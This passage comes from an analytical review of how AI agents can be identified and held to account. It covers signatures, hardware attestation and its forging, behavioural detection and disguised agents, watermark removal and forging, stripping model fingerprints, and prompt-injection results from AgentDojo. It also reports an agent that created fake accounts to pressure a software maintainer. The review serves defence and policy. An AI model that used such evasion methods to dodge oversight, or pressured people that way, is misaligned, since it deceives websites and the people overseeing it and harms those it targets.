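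Delegation was a particular weakness. When a user authorises one agent, which passes part of the job to a second, which passes part of that to a third, no deployed protocol lets a website prove which person authorised the third agent's action. Each step should narrow what the next agent may do, but websites have no common way to compare the permissions. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone will not close the gaps. That seems too pessimistic about delegation, where much of what is missing is an agreed format for a chain of signatures. It is more plausible about an agent's intentions, which they argue no credential can establish.

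Otsuka and colleagues also report that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities. This figure and the 45.6 per cent for shared keys come from an industry report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing AI agents and so has an interest in showing that companies manage them badly. In its announcement of the report, Gravitee (2026) describes a survey of 750 technology executives and warns that 1.5 million agents could go "rogue". The announcement includes neither percentage, so it is unclear whether they are based on the same 750 people. Gravitee also says in the announcement that 47 per cent of agents are not monitored or secured, whereas Otsuka and colleagues cite the report as saying that 47.1 per cent are monitored or secured.

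Other surveys support the general picture, though identity vendors were involved in these too. *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent*, a Cloud Security Alliance survey with the vendor Aembit, found that 43 per cent of organisations relied on shared accounts for their agents and 52 per cent used workload identities. The second figure makes the figure of 21.9 per cent look low, unless the surveys measured different things. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which the vendor Strata commissioned, found that 21 per cent of organisations kept an up-to-date register of their agents.

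Few agents signed their requests on the open web. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that only one of its 30 products, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, did so. On 1 September 2026, an IETF working group adopted Web Bot Auth as a document intended to become a standard.

The US government is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative and published a concept paper on agent identity. The paper's subjects include authentication, authorisation and protection against prompt injection. By late April NIST had not issued implementation guidance on these subjects, and the US had no federal law on AI identity.

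### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves only access to a private key, so a thief who copies the key can sign as the operator. Chowdhury proposes making signatures expire within minutes, replacing keys regularly, and tying permissions and payments to one operator so that no other can use them. But expiry only limits how long a stolen request can be used. Someone who has stolen the key itself can sign new requests until the operator notices and replaces it, and perhaps for longer at sites that saved the old public key. Keeping the key inside a chip makes it harder to copy.

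A credential is also only as trustworthy as its issuer. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who takes over an issuer and has it approve a substituted model. As with digital emblems, checkers can stop trusting a careless issuer. This threat is serious for a small issuer but weaker for a company that vouches for millions of agents, because a site that stopped trusting that company would also turn away all the company's honest customers.

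Honest issuers and secure keys do not stop one operator from acquiring many identities. At AgentDID's prices, 1,000 valid identifiers would cost about $880, and an operator banned under one could return under another. The reverse also happens when hundreds of copies of an agent share one credential, for example to cast hundreds of votes. Sites can respond by limiting the requests from each operator and giving new identities little access until they have a good record. A banned operator then loses that record as well as the 88 cents paid for the identifier. However, honest newcomers have to wait just as long for more access.

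Privacy depends partly on how many people share an operator. A signature from a large company reveals little about which customer sent the agent, but someone who runs an agent from a personal website identifies themselves with every request. Chowdhury's design lets a newspaper recognise a subscriber's agent by a pseudonym, different for each site, without learning the subscriber's name. Otsuka and colleagues warn that even if the contents of credentials are hidden, a log of when and where a company's agents were checked could reveal much of what the company is doing. However, investigators may need such a log after an incident.

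Finally, Otsuka and colleagues argue that strict credential requirements favour organisations that can afford identity systems, whether or not they are trustworthy. The requirements may shut out hobbyists and small projects, and employees whose useful but unregistered agents are blocked may run them where nobody is monitoring.

Defenders of signatures can reply that Web Bot Auth needs no central registry, so anyone with a website can publish a key. Chowdhury would also let sites serve public pages to unsigned visitors and require signatures only for protected pages. This seems the better policy while so few agents sign, because a missing signature, like a silent transponder, is weak evidence of hostility. A site that blocked every unsigned agent it recognised would turn away many honest ones and still admit agents that pose as Chrome, because it would take them for people.

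## Markers tied to hardware: chips, radios and drones

Someone who copies an AI agent's files may also copy its private key, and the copied agent can then sign requests as the original does. If a chip holds the key and never releases it, a thief has to take the chip, and its owner will probably notice the loss.

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, tried to tie an agent to its key without special hardware. A program calculates the 416 weights of a small neural network from the agent's private key, and a public blockchain rejects any step by an agent whose weights do not match. Over 2.36 days the blockchain accepted every step by the genuine agent, and in a separate test it rejected a substituted network. But two agents with the same key had identical weights, so anyone who copies the key can rebuild the agent. The weights also come from a formula instead of training,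 so the method would not suit a language model as it stands.

### How remote attestation works

Intel and AMD sell server processors that can run a customer's software in a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The processor encrypts this machine's memory so that even the company that owns the server should not be able to read it. This is confidential computing. The customer is far away and cannot inspect the server, so the chip has to provide evidence of what it is running. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe AMD's version, which works roughly like this:

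1. As the virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The verifier, who wants to know what is running, sends a new random number as a challenge.
3. The security processor puts the random number, the measurement and the version of the chip's built-in software (its firmware) into a report, and signs the report with a key unique to that chip.
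4. The verifier tests the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to AMD.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with a value it has already approved. If they match, it sends the data or decryption keys that the software needs.

AI models usually also run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the verifier needs evidence about those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines a report from the Intel processor with one from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the check succeeds.

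### What attestation shows about an AI agent

A successful check shows that a genuine chip loaded exactly the approved software. If the measurement covers the model's weights, or if the measured software verifies their hash, the check also shows which model is running. This is stronger evidence than an agent card, in which an operator can name any model.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, points out that attestation proves what code the chip loaded, but not that the code is correct. A verifier who approves a measurement without studying the software knows only that the software has not changed.

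The measurement also describes the software as it was when it loaded. An operator can include the agent's standing instructions in it, but not a web page the agent reads an hour later. A prompt injection on that page can make the agent act against its owner without changing the measurement. The agent's tools often run on other people's servers, which the report doesn't cover.

The report also doesn't show what anyone wants the agent to do. Suppose two customers run the same approved agent, and one asks it to book a flight while the other asks it to find stolen passwords. Both copies produce the same measurement, and the encryption that protects customers' privacy hides both requests from the server's owner.

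*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, similarly distinguishes evidence of an agent's technical state from evidence that someone can govern it. Governing it also requires that its permissions fit the task, that someone is responsible for its actions, and that people can still intervene.

Even the technical evidence has gaps. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers sharing a large Blackwell system can verify the processor and the state of the GPUs, but not the program that manages the connections between GPUs or the routing tables it sets.

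### Relayed reports

The verifier also has to know that the report came from the machine at the other end of the connection. In slides for an IETF meeting in July, Sardar (2026) showed how an attacker could forward a verifier's challenge to a genuine AI agent and send back the agent's report.

Engineers have tried to prevent relay attacks by tying the report to the encrypted connection while the two computers are setting it up. Sardar and colleagues examined seven ways of doing so with ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for flaws, and found that none prevented relay. Some of the attacks require a temporary key from the protected machine, which an attacker might get through a bug or careless setup, but none requires physical access to the server.

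SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists the system that processes WhatsApp messages with Meta's AI among those affected. In September Sardar and colleagues still considered it vulnerable. They propose setting up the connection fully before tying the report to a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. One supplier, Privasys, switched to this order the same month, which suggests that the problem is a design mistake rather than a limit of attestation.

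The timing checks that catch many relays between aircraft would be of little use here, because ordinary internet delays often vary by more than a millisecond. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in that time.

### Physical attacks on server chips

A server's memory sits on separate boards that plug in next to the processor. An attacker can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the memory and the processor to watch or disturb the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but in current server chips the same data written to the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An attacker who has seen enough traffic can work out what the repeated pieces mean without breaking the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a root cause of the recent attacks.

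Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did this with less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system. They extracted the key used to authenticate reports from an Intel machine with all its security updates, and could then sign any report they liked. They also passed Nvidia's check while running AI software without protection, by presenting another computer's GPU report as their own.

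A stolen key of this kind makes false marks cheap. If an attacker spends $20,000 on a server and an interposer and then vouches for 10,000 fake agents, each false mark costs $2. Verifiers could notice that all the reports trace back to one chip, but only if they compare the reports they receive with one another.

In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged a report without stealing a key. Their interposer, built from $159 in parts, makes the memory discard selected updates. The processor then reads the old contents as if they were current, because the encryption does not show how recent the data is. The researchers used this to overwrite the measurement of their own backdoored virtual machine with that of a trusted one, and Intel's hardware signed a valid report containing the false measurement. Earlier interposers could only observe the current type of memory, not interfere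 with it, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

DDRop requires control of the server's software and brief, one-time physical access to install the board. A data centre technician could install it, and so could someone who handles the server during delivery.

Intel and AMD had already declined to treat such attacks as flaws in their products. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update could not change how existing chips encrypt memory.

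This position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers. Attestation is much less reassuring when the server's owner is the person under suspicion. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that admit any computer with a valid report, wherever it is. An AI agent from an unknown operator presents the same problem, because the operator may have physical access to the chip and be able to tamper with it.

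Some networks have responded by checking that a server is in a known data centre, or by accepting only listed chips. Both are sensible, but they mean trusting whoever guards the building as well as the chip's manufacturer. They also exclude honest people who run agents at home.

Two attacks on AMD chips in 2026 needed no physical access. AMD calculates each chip's signing key from a secret seed, which it hashes fewer times for newer firmware. In simplified form, firmware version 10 receives the seed after 245 rounds of hashing and version 11 after 244. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an attacker who breaks into version 10 should not be able to sign as version 11. Shen and Qin loaded old firmware with a known flaw onto AMD's first generation of these chips and recovered the unhashed seed. They could then sign as any version, so even a verifier who insisted on the latest update would have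 accepted their reports.

In the other attack, XCA's *Mior* (2026), malicious software on the server diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. This prevents important memory protections from being set up and lets the attacker forge valid reports. AMD does consider software attacks its responsibility, and it published a security notice about the firmware flaw that Shen and Qin exploited.

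### Physical unclonable functions

A well-equipped laboratory may be able to find a key stored on a chip. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a secret from accidental differences in manufacture. Transistors vary slightly even between chips of the same design, so the faster of two signal paths on one chip may be the slower on another. The circuit compares many pairs of paths and turns the results into bits. Error correction removes small variations between readings, so the chip can rebuild the same key whenever it needs it, without storing it while the power is off.

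In 2007 Edward Suh and Srinivas Devadas tested this on 15 reprogrammable chips of the same model, taking 128 bits from each. On average, about 46 per cent of the bits differed between two chips, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. When they read the same chip again at a different temperature and voltage, fewer than one bit in 128 changed on average. The sample was small, but the gap between 46 per cent and less than 1 per cent is easily wide enough to tell the chips apart.

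Imitation is a bigger problem for PUFs that answer challenges directly. In 2010 Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues simulated a common design with 64 stages and trained a simple machine-learning program on 2,555 challenges and their answers. The program predicted 99 per cent of new answers correctly. An impostor with such a program would not need to copy the chip. The team also broke several designs that were more complicated, though these required more examples. A PUF that only produces a key, and never reveals its raw answers, does not give an attacker this training data.

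A chip with a PUF key can still be copied. In 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues read the pattern of ones and zeros that a chip's memory forms when the chip is switched on, a common source of PUF keys, and then altered a second chip with an ion beam until it formed the same pattern. The attack takes specialised equipment and a chip to experiment on, so it is a realistic threat from a state but not from most criminals.

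Manufacturing differences may also help to identify GPUs that have no suitable built-in key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognising a particular GPU by small differences in its memory timing, combined with evidence of its location on the network. An ordinary customer could run the test without the manufacturer's help. But like a PUF, the test identifies the chip, not the software running on it.

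### Recognising radios by their flaws

Radio transmitters have manufacturing differences too. One may transmit slightly above its intended frequency, while another distorts the signal a little as it switches on. In radio fingerprinting, a receiver learns these flaws and can then recognise the transmitter, even if it sends no name or a false one. Unlike most of the marks in the earlier sections, a radio fingerprint does not require the bearer's cooperation.

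Vladimir Brik and colleagues reported in 2008 that they could tell apart more than 130 wireless network cards of the same model with over 99 per cent accuracy. Later work found that such results can depend heavily on the surroundings. Walls and furniture reflect and distort radio waves, and a program may learn those distortions instead of the transmitter's flaws. In 2020, Amani Al-Shawabka and colleagues reported that, in experiments with 20 devices that had nominally identical radios, these effects cut accuracy from 85 per cent to 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

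Attackers can also imitate the flaws. Boris Danev and colleagues showed in 2010 that a programmable radio could reproduce the features some systems rely on, or replay a recorded signal with its flaws intact. The brief distortion at the start of a transmission was harder to imitate, because the attacker's own antenna and surroundings alter it.

Radio fingerprinting could help to recognise a nearby drone or robot, preferably alongside a cryptographic check. A website cannot use it to recognise an AI agent, because the signal flaws that identify a transmitter are lost once the first receiver turns the signal into data.

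### Drone Remote ID

The United States requires many civilian drones to broadcast an identifying mark. Since March 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has enforced a rule called Remote ID, which covers most drones heavier than 250 grams. The drone must transmit, about once a second, an identification number, its position, height and speed, the time, and the position of the pilot or the take-off point. It uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so people nearby can receive this on a phone. The European Union has a similar requirement.

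The American rule does not require drones to sign their messages. The technical standard that most manufacturers follow allows signatures, and in 2024 the IETF published a format for signed messages. An unsigned message shows only what someone transmitted, not whether it is true, much like a user-agent string sent to a website. Hobbyists have published software that makes a cheap Wi-Fi board broadcast the positions of drones that do not exist.

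How far a drone's marker can be trusted depends heavily on the drone's own software. In 2023 Nico Schiller and colleagues studied DroneID, an older tracking system that the Chinese manufacturer DJI built into its drones. Its messages were not encrypted, so anyone with inexpensive radio equipment could read the pilot's position. They also found 16 security flaws in DJI products, some of which gave them full control of two drone models. A pilot with that control could switch off or bypass the drone's safeguards, and a signature would not help if the pilot could also tell the drone what to sign.

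The authorities had trouble getting pilots to comply with Remote ID and police to use it. The FAA postponed enforcement by six months, partly because owners of older drones could not get the add-on transmitters they needed. In June 2024 the GAO reported that the local police forces it interviewed knew little about Remote ID. Compliance is also hard to measure with a receiver alone, because a receiver detects only the drones that transmit. Finding the others takes radar, cameras or another kind of detector.

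A drone that broadcasts nothing may be too light to need Remote ID, or it may have a fault. Its pilot may also be hiding, and not always for a bad reason, since an angry neighbour could use the broadcast to find them.

Still, Remote ID is easier to check than most claims an AI agent makes. If a broadcast puts a drone 100 metres above a stadium, an observer who looks up and sees nothing there can tell it is false without any cryptography. But even an accurate broadcast does not reveal whether a person or an AI system is flying the drone, or why.

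### When a marked machine is captured

A captor may want the key inside a machine. Laboratories often attack a chip from the back because layers of metal wiring cover the circuits on the front. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. A chip can also erase its key when it detects an intrusion. This makes the key harder to steal, but a sensor that reacts to heat or a hard landing may also erase a friendly machine's key.

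A captor often does not need the key, because a robot captured intact still has its approved software, chip and radio. It answers challenges correctly, its measurement matches the approved value, and its transmitter has the same flaws as before. Like a captured military transponder, it can make an enemy appear friendly. If the robot accepts orders from anyone holding its control tablet, the captor can use it as the owner did. Otherwise, the captor may still be able to mislead it by controlling what its cameras see.

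Servers are somewhat safer because a thief usually has to unplug them. The protected memory then becomes unreadable, and the software needs new decryption keys from its owner before it can start again. An owner who knows about the theft can refuse to send the keys. A battery-powered robot or drone stays on while someone carries it away, so it may keep working until its credentials expire.

Short expiry times limit how long a captor can use a captured robot's credential. Suppose headquarters renews each robot's credential every hour and notices a capture after 20 minutes. The captor could use the credential for less than an hour if no renewal falls within those 20 minutes, and for up to 80 minutes if one does. Renewing credentials every five minutes would shorten this time, but, as with transponder keys, friendly robots would miss renewals more often, and their own side would then fail to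 recognize them.

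## Recognising agents by behaviour, and marked agents that turn hostile

A signature or an attestation report is available only if an agent's operator chooses to provide one, and few do. But every agent that uses a website has to connect, load pages, type, scroll and click, and it does these things differently from a person and from other agents. As with radio fingerprinting, the website can observe these differences without the agent's cooperation.

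### Three tests on purpose-built websites

In 2026 three research groups built websites, sent agents and people to them, and trained software to tell the visitors apart. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) focused on behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combined behaviour with signals from the connection. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) did not use behaviour. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software misses members of a group or wrongly adds others to it.

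| | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Atlas, Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Skyvern | AutoGen, Browser Use, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Skyvern | Browser Use, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, OpenClaw, Skyvern |
| People | 56 students on their own computers | 30 volunteers on the researchers' laptop | The researchers, on two machines |
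| Signals | Behaviour, browser details | Behaviour, timing of requests, encryption set-up, request headers | Internet address, encryption set-up, browser details |
| Best result | F1 of 1.00 | 100% accuracy | 99.3% accuracy |
| Agents absent from the training data | Not designed for them | Not tested | Not tested |
| Disguised agents | Not tested | Not tested | Stealth modes, often easier to spot |

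In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agents behaved very differently from the students. The students moved the pointer across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole passages into a text field. Manus pressed keys one by one, but an average of 1.4 milliseconds apart, far faster than anyone can type. The students typed slowly and unevenly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last.

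Behaviour takes time to observe. Wang and colleagues' software needed about three minutes of it to perform best, or one minute if it could also use browser details such as screen size and fonts. Connection signals are available sooner, and Kang and colleagues' software had an F1 score above 0.6 after three requests. However, the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents connected in almost the same way, and only their behaviour reliably distinguished them.

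An agent that runs on its user's own computer is harder to recognise from the connection, because it shares the user's internet address and often their browser. Agents that run in a company's data centre are easier to recognise. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and a processor with 13 cores, and Wang and colleagues recorded the same two figures. Agreement between separate groups is better evidence that the trace is real than a high score from one of them.

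### How far to trust the scores

All three groups trained and tested their software on visits by the same agents to the same sites. When Wang and colleagues left one of their three tasks out of the training, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80. The software had apparently learned how each agent books a flight or shops, as well as how it types and clicks. Adding browser details kept the score above 0.93, but those details depend on the computers used in the test.

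The perfect score in *Whose Agent Are You?* may be partly due to its unusual test pages. On one page a button appeared only when the pointer rested on a panel, and AutoGen and Browser Use were the only agents to click it. The other four agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs. The software had a record of which pages each visitor had opened, so it may have relied on habits that would not show on an ordinary site. Every volunteer used the same laptop, so the connection signals for "human" all came from one computer, but the combined score did not change when Kang and colleagues repeated the test without the signals most likely to identify a device.

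Of the three groups, only Fayolle and colleagues tested disguises, and they found that stealth modes often backfired. Crawl4AI's stealth mode reported a permission setting that does not exist in normal browsers. Browser Use's stealth mode connected from data-centre IP addresses with a bad reputation, although its ordinary cloud mode used home ones. A disguise has to fit everything else about the visitor, so Skorzeny's men practised American mannerisms as well as wearing the uniform.

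More careful disguises may work. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four programs that sorted visitors into humans and bots mistook between 30 and 39 per cent of agents for humans. With "agent" as a third category, the software missed no agents, even when they replayed recorded human pointer movements. But all the agent sessions came from Claude using one automation tool, Playwright, and the software recognised how Playwright delivers clicks. The human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read web pages, and this difference in tasks may have made the groups easier to separate.

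Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built a disguised agent and report in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that published agent detectors accepted its artificial typing and mouse movements as human. So far, the evidence that agents can be recognised is strong for those that make no serious effort to hide and weak for determined impostors.

Recognising an agent also does not stop it. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence that Fayolle and colleagues set up, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools. The same visits contained enough information to identify both agents, but the defences evidently did not use it.

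### Canary tokens

A canary token is a piece of invented information that someone plants to see where it turns up. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted them on 20 websites about fictitious people and companies. Each site gave different facts to different visitors. For example, one crawler might read that a fictitious person called Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. Two months later the researchers asked 22 chatbots about these people and companies. A chatbot that answered "Los Angeles" had probably received what the second crawler read.

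They traced 18 of the 22 chatbots to at least one crawler. The other four returned nothing about the sites. Six chatbots repeated facts the sites had shown only to visitors using the name of an ordinary browser, and one of them, Kimi, seemed to rotate through many such names. Ten repeated facts shown only to search engine crawlers. Chatbots may therefore still get a site's content through Google or Brave even if its owner blocks every known AI crawler.

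A chatbot might also guess a planted fact. To limit false matches, Seiden and colleagues disregarded any crawler linked to a chatbot by only one token, and discarded numbers and ambiguous words. They drew each token from at least 1,000 possibilities, so two random guesses would match a particular visitor's facts about once in a million attempts. But each site had on average 592 distinct visitors, so the chance of matching any one of them is closer to one in 1,700, which is still low enough to make the main findings credible.

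This method needs no earlier sample of the crawler's behaviour, and a false name does not defeat it. But it works only if a system repeats what it has read, perhaps weeks later, and an agent that buys tickets or deletes files may never do so. A cautious operator could also fetch a page under several names and compare the copies to find the planted facts.

### What a trace identifies

The signals studied reveal different things about a visitor. A lack of pointer movement suggests automation. A particular screen size and typing rhythm may point to a product, such as ChatGPT Agent. An internet address can point to an operator if it belongs to a company's own network, but many agents connect from their users' homes or from rented servers.

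An agent's behaviour may even reveal which model it runs on. For *Known By Their Actions* (2026), Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues ran 14 models in the same harness, the software that lets a model operate a browser. From the order and timing of clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, their classifier recognised the most distinctive model with an F1 score of 0.96 on one set of tasks. It did little better than chance when the same models ran in another harness, until the researchers added examples from that harness to the training data. It was also poor at flagging models that were not in its training data, and the model it recognised best after training was among the hardest to flag when left out.

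A trace of this kind can put an honest agent at risk. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a hostile website could work out which model is visiting and then show it a prompt injection known to work on that model. Other visitors, including anyone inspecting the site, would see a normal page. British night fighters similarly used Perfectos to find German aircraft by the signals from their identification transponders. German crews could switch the transponders off, but an agent cannot use a website without making clicks that could identify it.

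These findings don't show whether a visitor is hostile. Browser Use leaves much the same traces whether its user wants to book a train or test stolen passwords, and a person typing at a normal speed may be a thief. The software in these studies learned to separate agents from people, and no group trained it on both harmful and harmless tasks by the same agent.

A site that blocks everything it recognises as an agent will therefore turn away many harmless visitors. Suppose it receives 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them from agents, and 50 of those agents are hostile. The best result of Fayolle and colleagues had an overall error rate of 0.7 per cent. If the site's software misjudges both people and agents at that rate, it will flag 693 people and 993 agents. Blocking them all would stop nearly all the hostile agents, along with more than 1,600 other visitors.

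These errors would also affect some people more than others. Someone who navigates a page by keyboard, dictates text or lets a password manager fill in a form may produce no pointer movement and few keystrokes, much like an agent. None of the three groups reports how its software treats such people. Being mistaken for a hostile agent usually costs a person access to a web page, not their life as it might in war, but the loss can be serious if the page belongs to a bank or a benefits office. Giving doubtful visitors an extra check would do less harm than blocking them.

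### How long a fingerprint lasts

A change to the product can alter an agent's traces at any time. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser details change during their tests, and Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months. A user's instruction may also alter the traces, as when Claude for Chrome, which normally filled a text field in one step, was told to type key by key and did so.

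Defenders can often adapt when an agent changes its behaviour. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between an agent's actions, their classifier did much worse, but seconds of retraining on delayed examples restored most of its accuracy. It is harder to obtain examples known to come from the agent in question. Researchers can run a commercial agent as often as they like to collect examples, but the operator of a disguised agent will not supply any.

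Like a field sign, a behavioural trace is probably most useful before the other side has studied it. Each published list of signals helps websites recognise agents, but developers can also use it to work out what to change.

### Watermarks in text

Text that an agent writes can itself carry a mark, such as the watermark that AgentDID's issuers use to check which model an agent runs on. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each new word. The model is then slightly more likely to choose green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words.

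If each list holds half the vocabulary, ordinary text of *T* words should contain about *T*/2 green ones. For *g* green words, the detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) ÷ (√*T*/2).

If 140 of 200 words are green, *z* is about 5.7, and the chance of finding at least that many green words in unmarked text is less than one in ten million. If 14 of 20 words are green, the proportion is the same, but *z* is only 1.8, and unmarked text would contain at least that many about once in 17 attempts. The mark is therefore hard to detect when an agent mostly clicks buttons and sends short commands.

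Rewriting can remove a watermark. *Vaporizer* (2026) tested several attacks on SynthID, Google's watermark, and found that automatic paraphrasing offered the best balance between removing the mark and preserving the text. Swapping or deleting words achieved less. Replacing words with synonyms made grammatical errors increase rapidly once the attack had changed more than about 15 per cent of the text. SynthID resisted better than one other design tested and worse than another. *MarkSec* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, warns that measuring only removal can overstate how strong an attack is in practice, since removing the mark gains an attacker little if it ruins the text.

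Forging is the more serious problem for anyone using a watermark as proof of origin. *DITTO* (2025) imitated both a red-and-green watermark and SynthID through distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. *RLSpoofer* (2026) forged several kinds of watermark after learning from a limited number of human texts paired with watermarked rewrites. Neither attack needed the secret key. A hostile operator could forge a watermark to make its agent's messages look like a trusted model's, or to get that model's developer blamed for them.

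An attacker can mislead a detector even more simply by changing a few words in genuine watermarked text. Adding "not" to a safety instruction reverses its meaning and leaves nearly all the green words in place. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) notes that the model's owner may then get the blame for harmful text that the model did not write. Making a watermark survive light editing helps prevent its removal but makes this attack easier. Some newer designs try to distinguish edits that change the meaning from edits that do not.

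### Fingerprints inside models

Developers who publish a model's weights may want to recognise the model later inside someone else's product. They can train it to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspected product gives that answer when asked the question, it probably contains the model. The question and answer work like a password, except that the person running the model may not know they exist.

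The attacker has a large advantage because they control the computer on which the model runs. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) tested several popular schemes and found ways to bypass most of them completely. Some attacks detect the secret question as it comes in, while others detect or suppress the unusual answer on its way out. Further training can also remove a fingerprint. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that breaks the link between question and answer, then restores the model's general abilities. One countermeasure is to plant tens of thousands of fingerprints, so that removing them all is impractical.

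These marks are meant to settle disputes about ownership. A successful test would show that an agent contains a certain model, which thousands of honest and dishonest operators may be using.

### When a correctly marked agent does harm

Even if every agent carried a mark that nobody could forge, steal or remove, some marked agents would still do harm. An agent may follow a prompt injection, its operator may give it a harmful order, or it may carry out a harmless order by harmful means.

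Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues measured the first danger in 2024 with AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which agents handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and office chat. They gave the agents 97 ordinary tasks. In 629 test cases, they planted an attacker's instruction in text the agent would read while working, such as an email or a bank transaction. With no special defence, OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the attacker's instruction in about half of the cases under the main attack.

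A separate program that looked for planted instructions cut the rate to about 8 per cent. But it also raised many false alarms, and the agent then completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks. Models have changed a lot since 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to what current agents would do. The experiment is still good evidence about marks, because a valid signature would not have changed any of the results.

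A harmful order from the operator is easier to deal with in one respect, because the agent's signature correctly identifies who is responsible. If a company has its agent post a thousand false reviews, the victims know whom to complain to. The prospect of complaints may deter a company with a reputation to lose, but it will not deter an operator who obtained the identity for a few cents and plans to discard it.

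An agent can also use bad means to pursue a goal that its operator considers legitimate. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. A credential that names the operator and the model gives no warning of such conduct.

The three cases may look the same to a website under attack, but they call for different remedies. The developer may need to make a misled agent harder to mislead, the authorities may need to punish an operator who gave a criminal order, and a model that repeatedly chooses harmful means may have to be withdrawn. A fine can deter an operator from giving harmful orders, but it can only encourage more care from the operator of a misled agent, who never decided to attack anyone.

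### Limiting the damage

Since no mark can guarantee good conduct, it makes sense to restrict what a marked agent can do. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple version in which the agent chose the tools it would need for its task before reading any outside text, and lost access to the rest. An agent summarising emails could then read messages but not send them, even if the messages contained instructions to do so. This cut the attack's success rate to about 7 per cent.

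The method fails where the task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in about 17 per cent of the test cases. An agent that pays an invoice must be able to make payments, and a planted sentence may cause it to pay the wrong account. Narrower permissions would help. The owner could allow one payment of up to £200 to a named supplier, and the bank could refuse anything else without judging whether the agent was honest. But someone has to work out those limits for every task, and an owner who has to approve each step may soon stop reading the requests.

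Short-lived credentials help less against a misled agent than against a thief. At one action per second, an agent can take 300 actions before a five-minute credential expires. It can then renew the credential normally, because it is still the genuine agent. Expiry limits the damage only if somebody notices the problem and refuses the renewal.

Revocation also depends on detection, and it stops every session that uses the revoked credential. If 1,000 sessions of an agent share one key and a web page misleads one of them, revoking the key also stops the 999 that were working properly. The operator may hesitate to do that, which gives the misled session more time. Separate credentials for each session, as Chan and colleagues' identifiers would allow, let the operator stop only the misled one. But if the same page could mislead every copy of the model, stopping them all may be the right decision.

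Sites can also base an agent's access on its record of conduct, as they can with new identities. A patient attacker can build a good record through small, honest transactions and then use it to cheat in a large one, so access should depend on the stakes as well as the record. A good record is also poor protection against prompt injection, because an agent may have an excellent record and never have faced a well-designed attack.

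An investigator needs the record to include the agent's actions, the owner's instructions and the text the agent read. Without the last two, it may be impossible to tell a misled agent from one that obeyed a criminal order. Such a record would often contain private messages, and the operator who keeps it may be the person under suspicion. The operator could deposit a hash of each day's record with somebody else. This would make later changes detectable without disclosing the contents, but it could not show that the record was complete when the hash was made.

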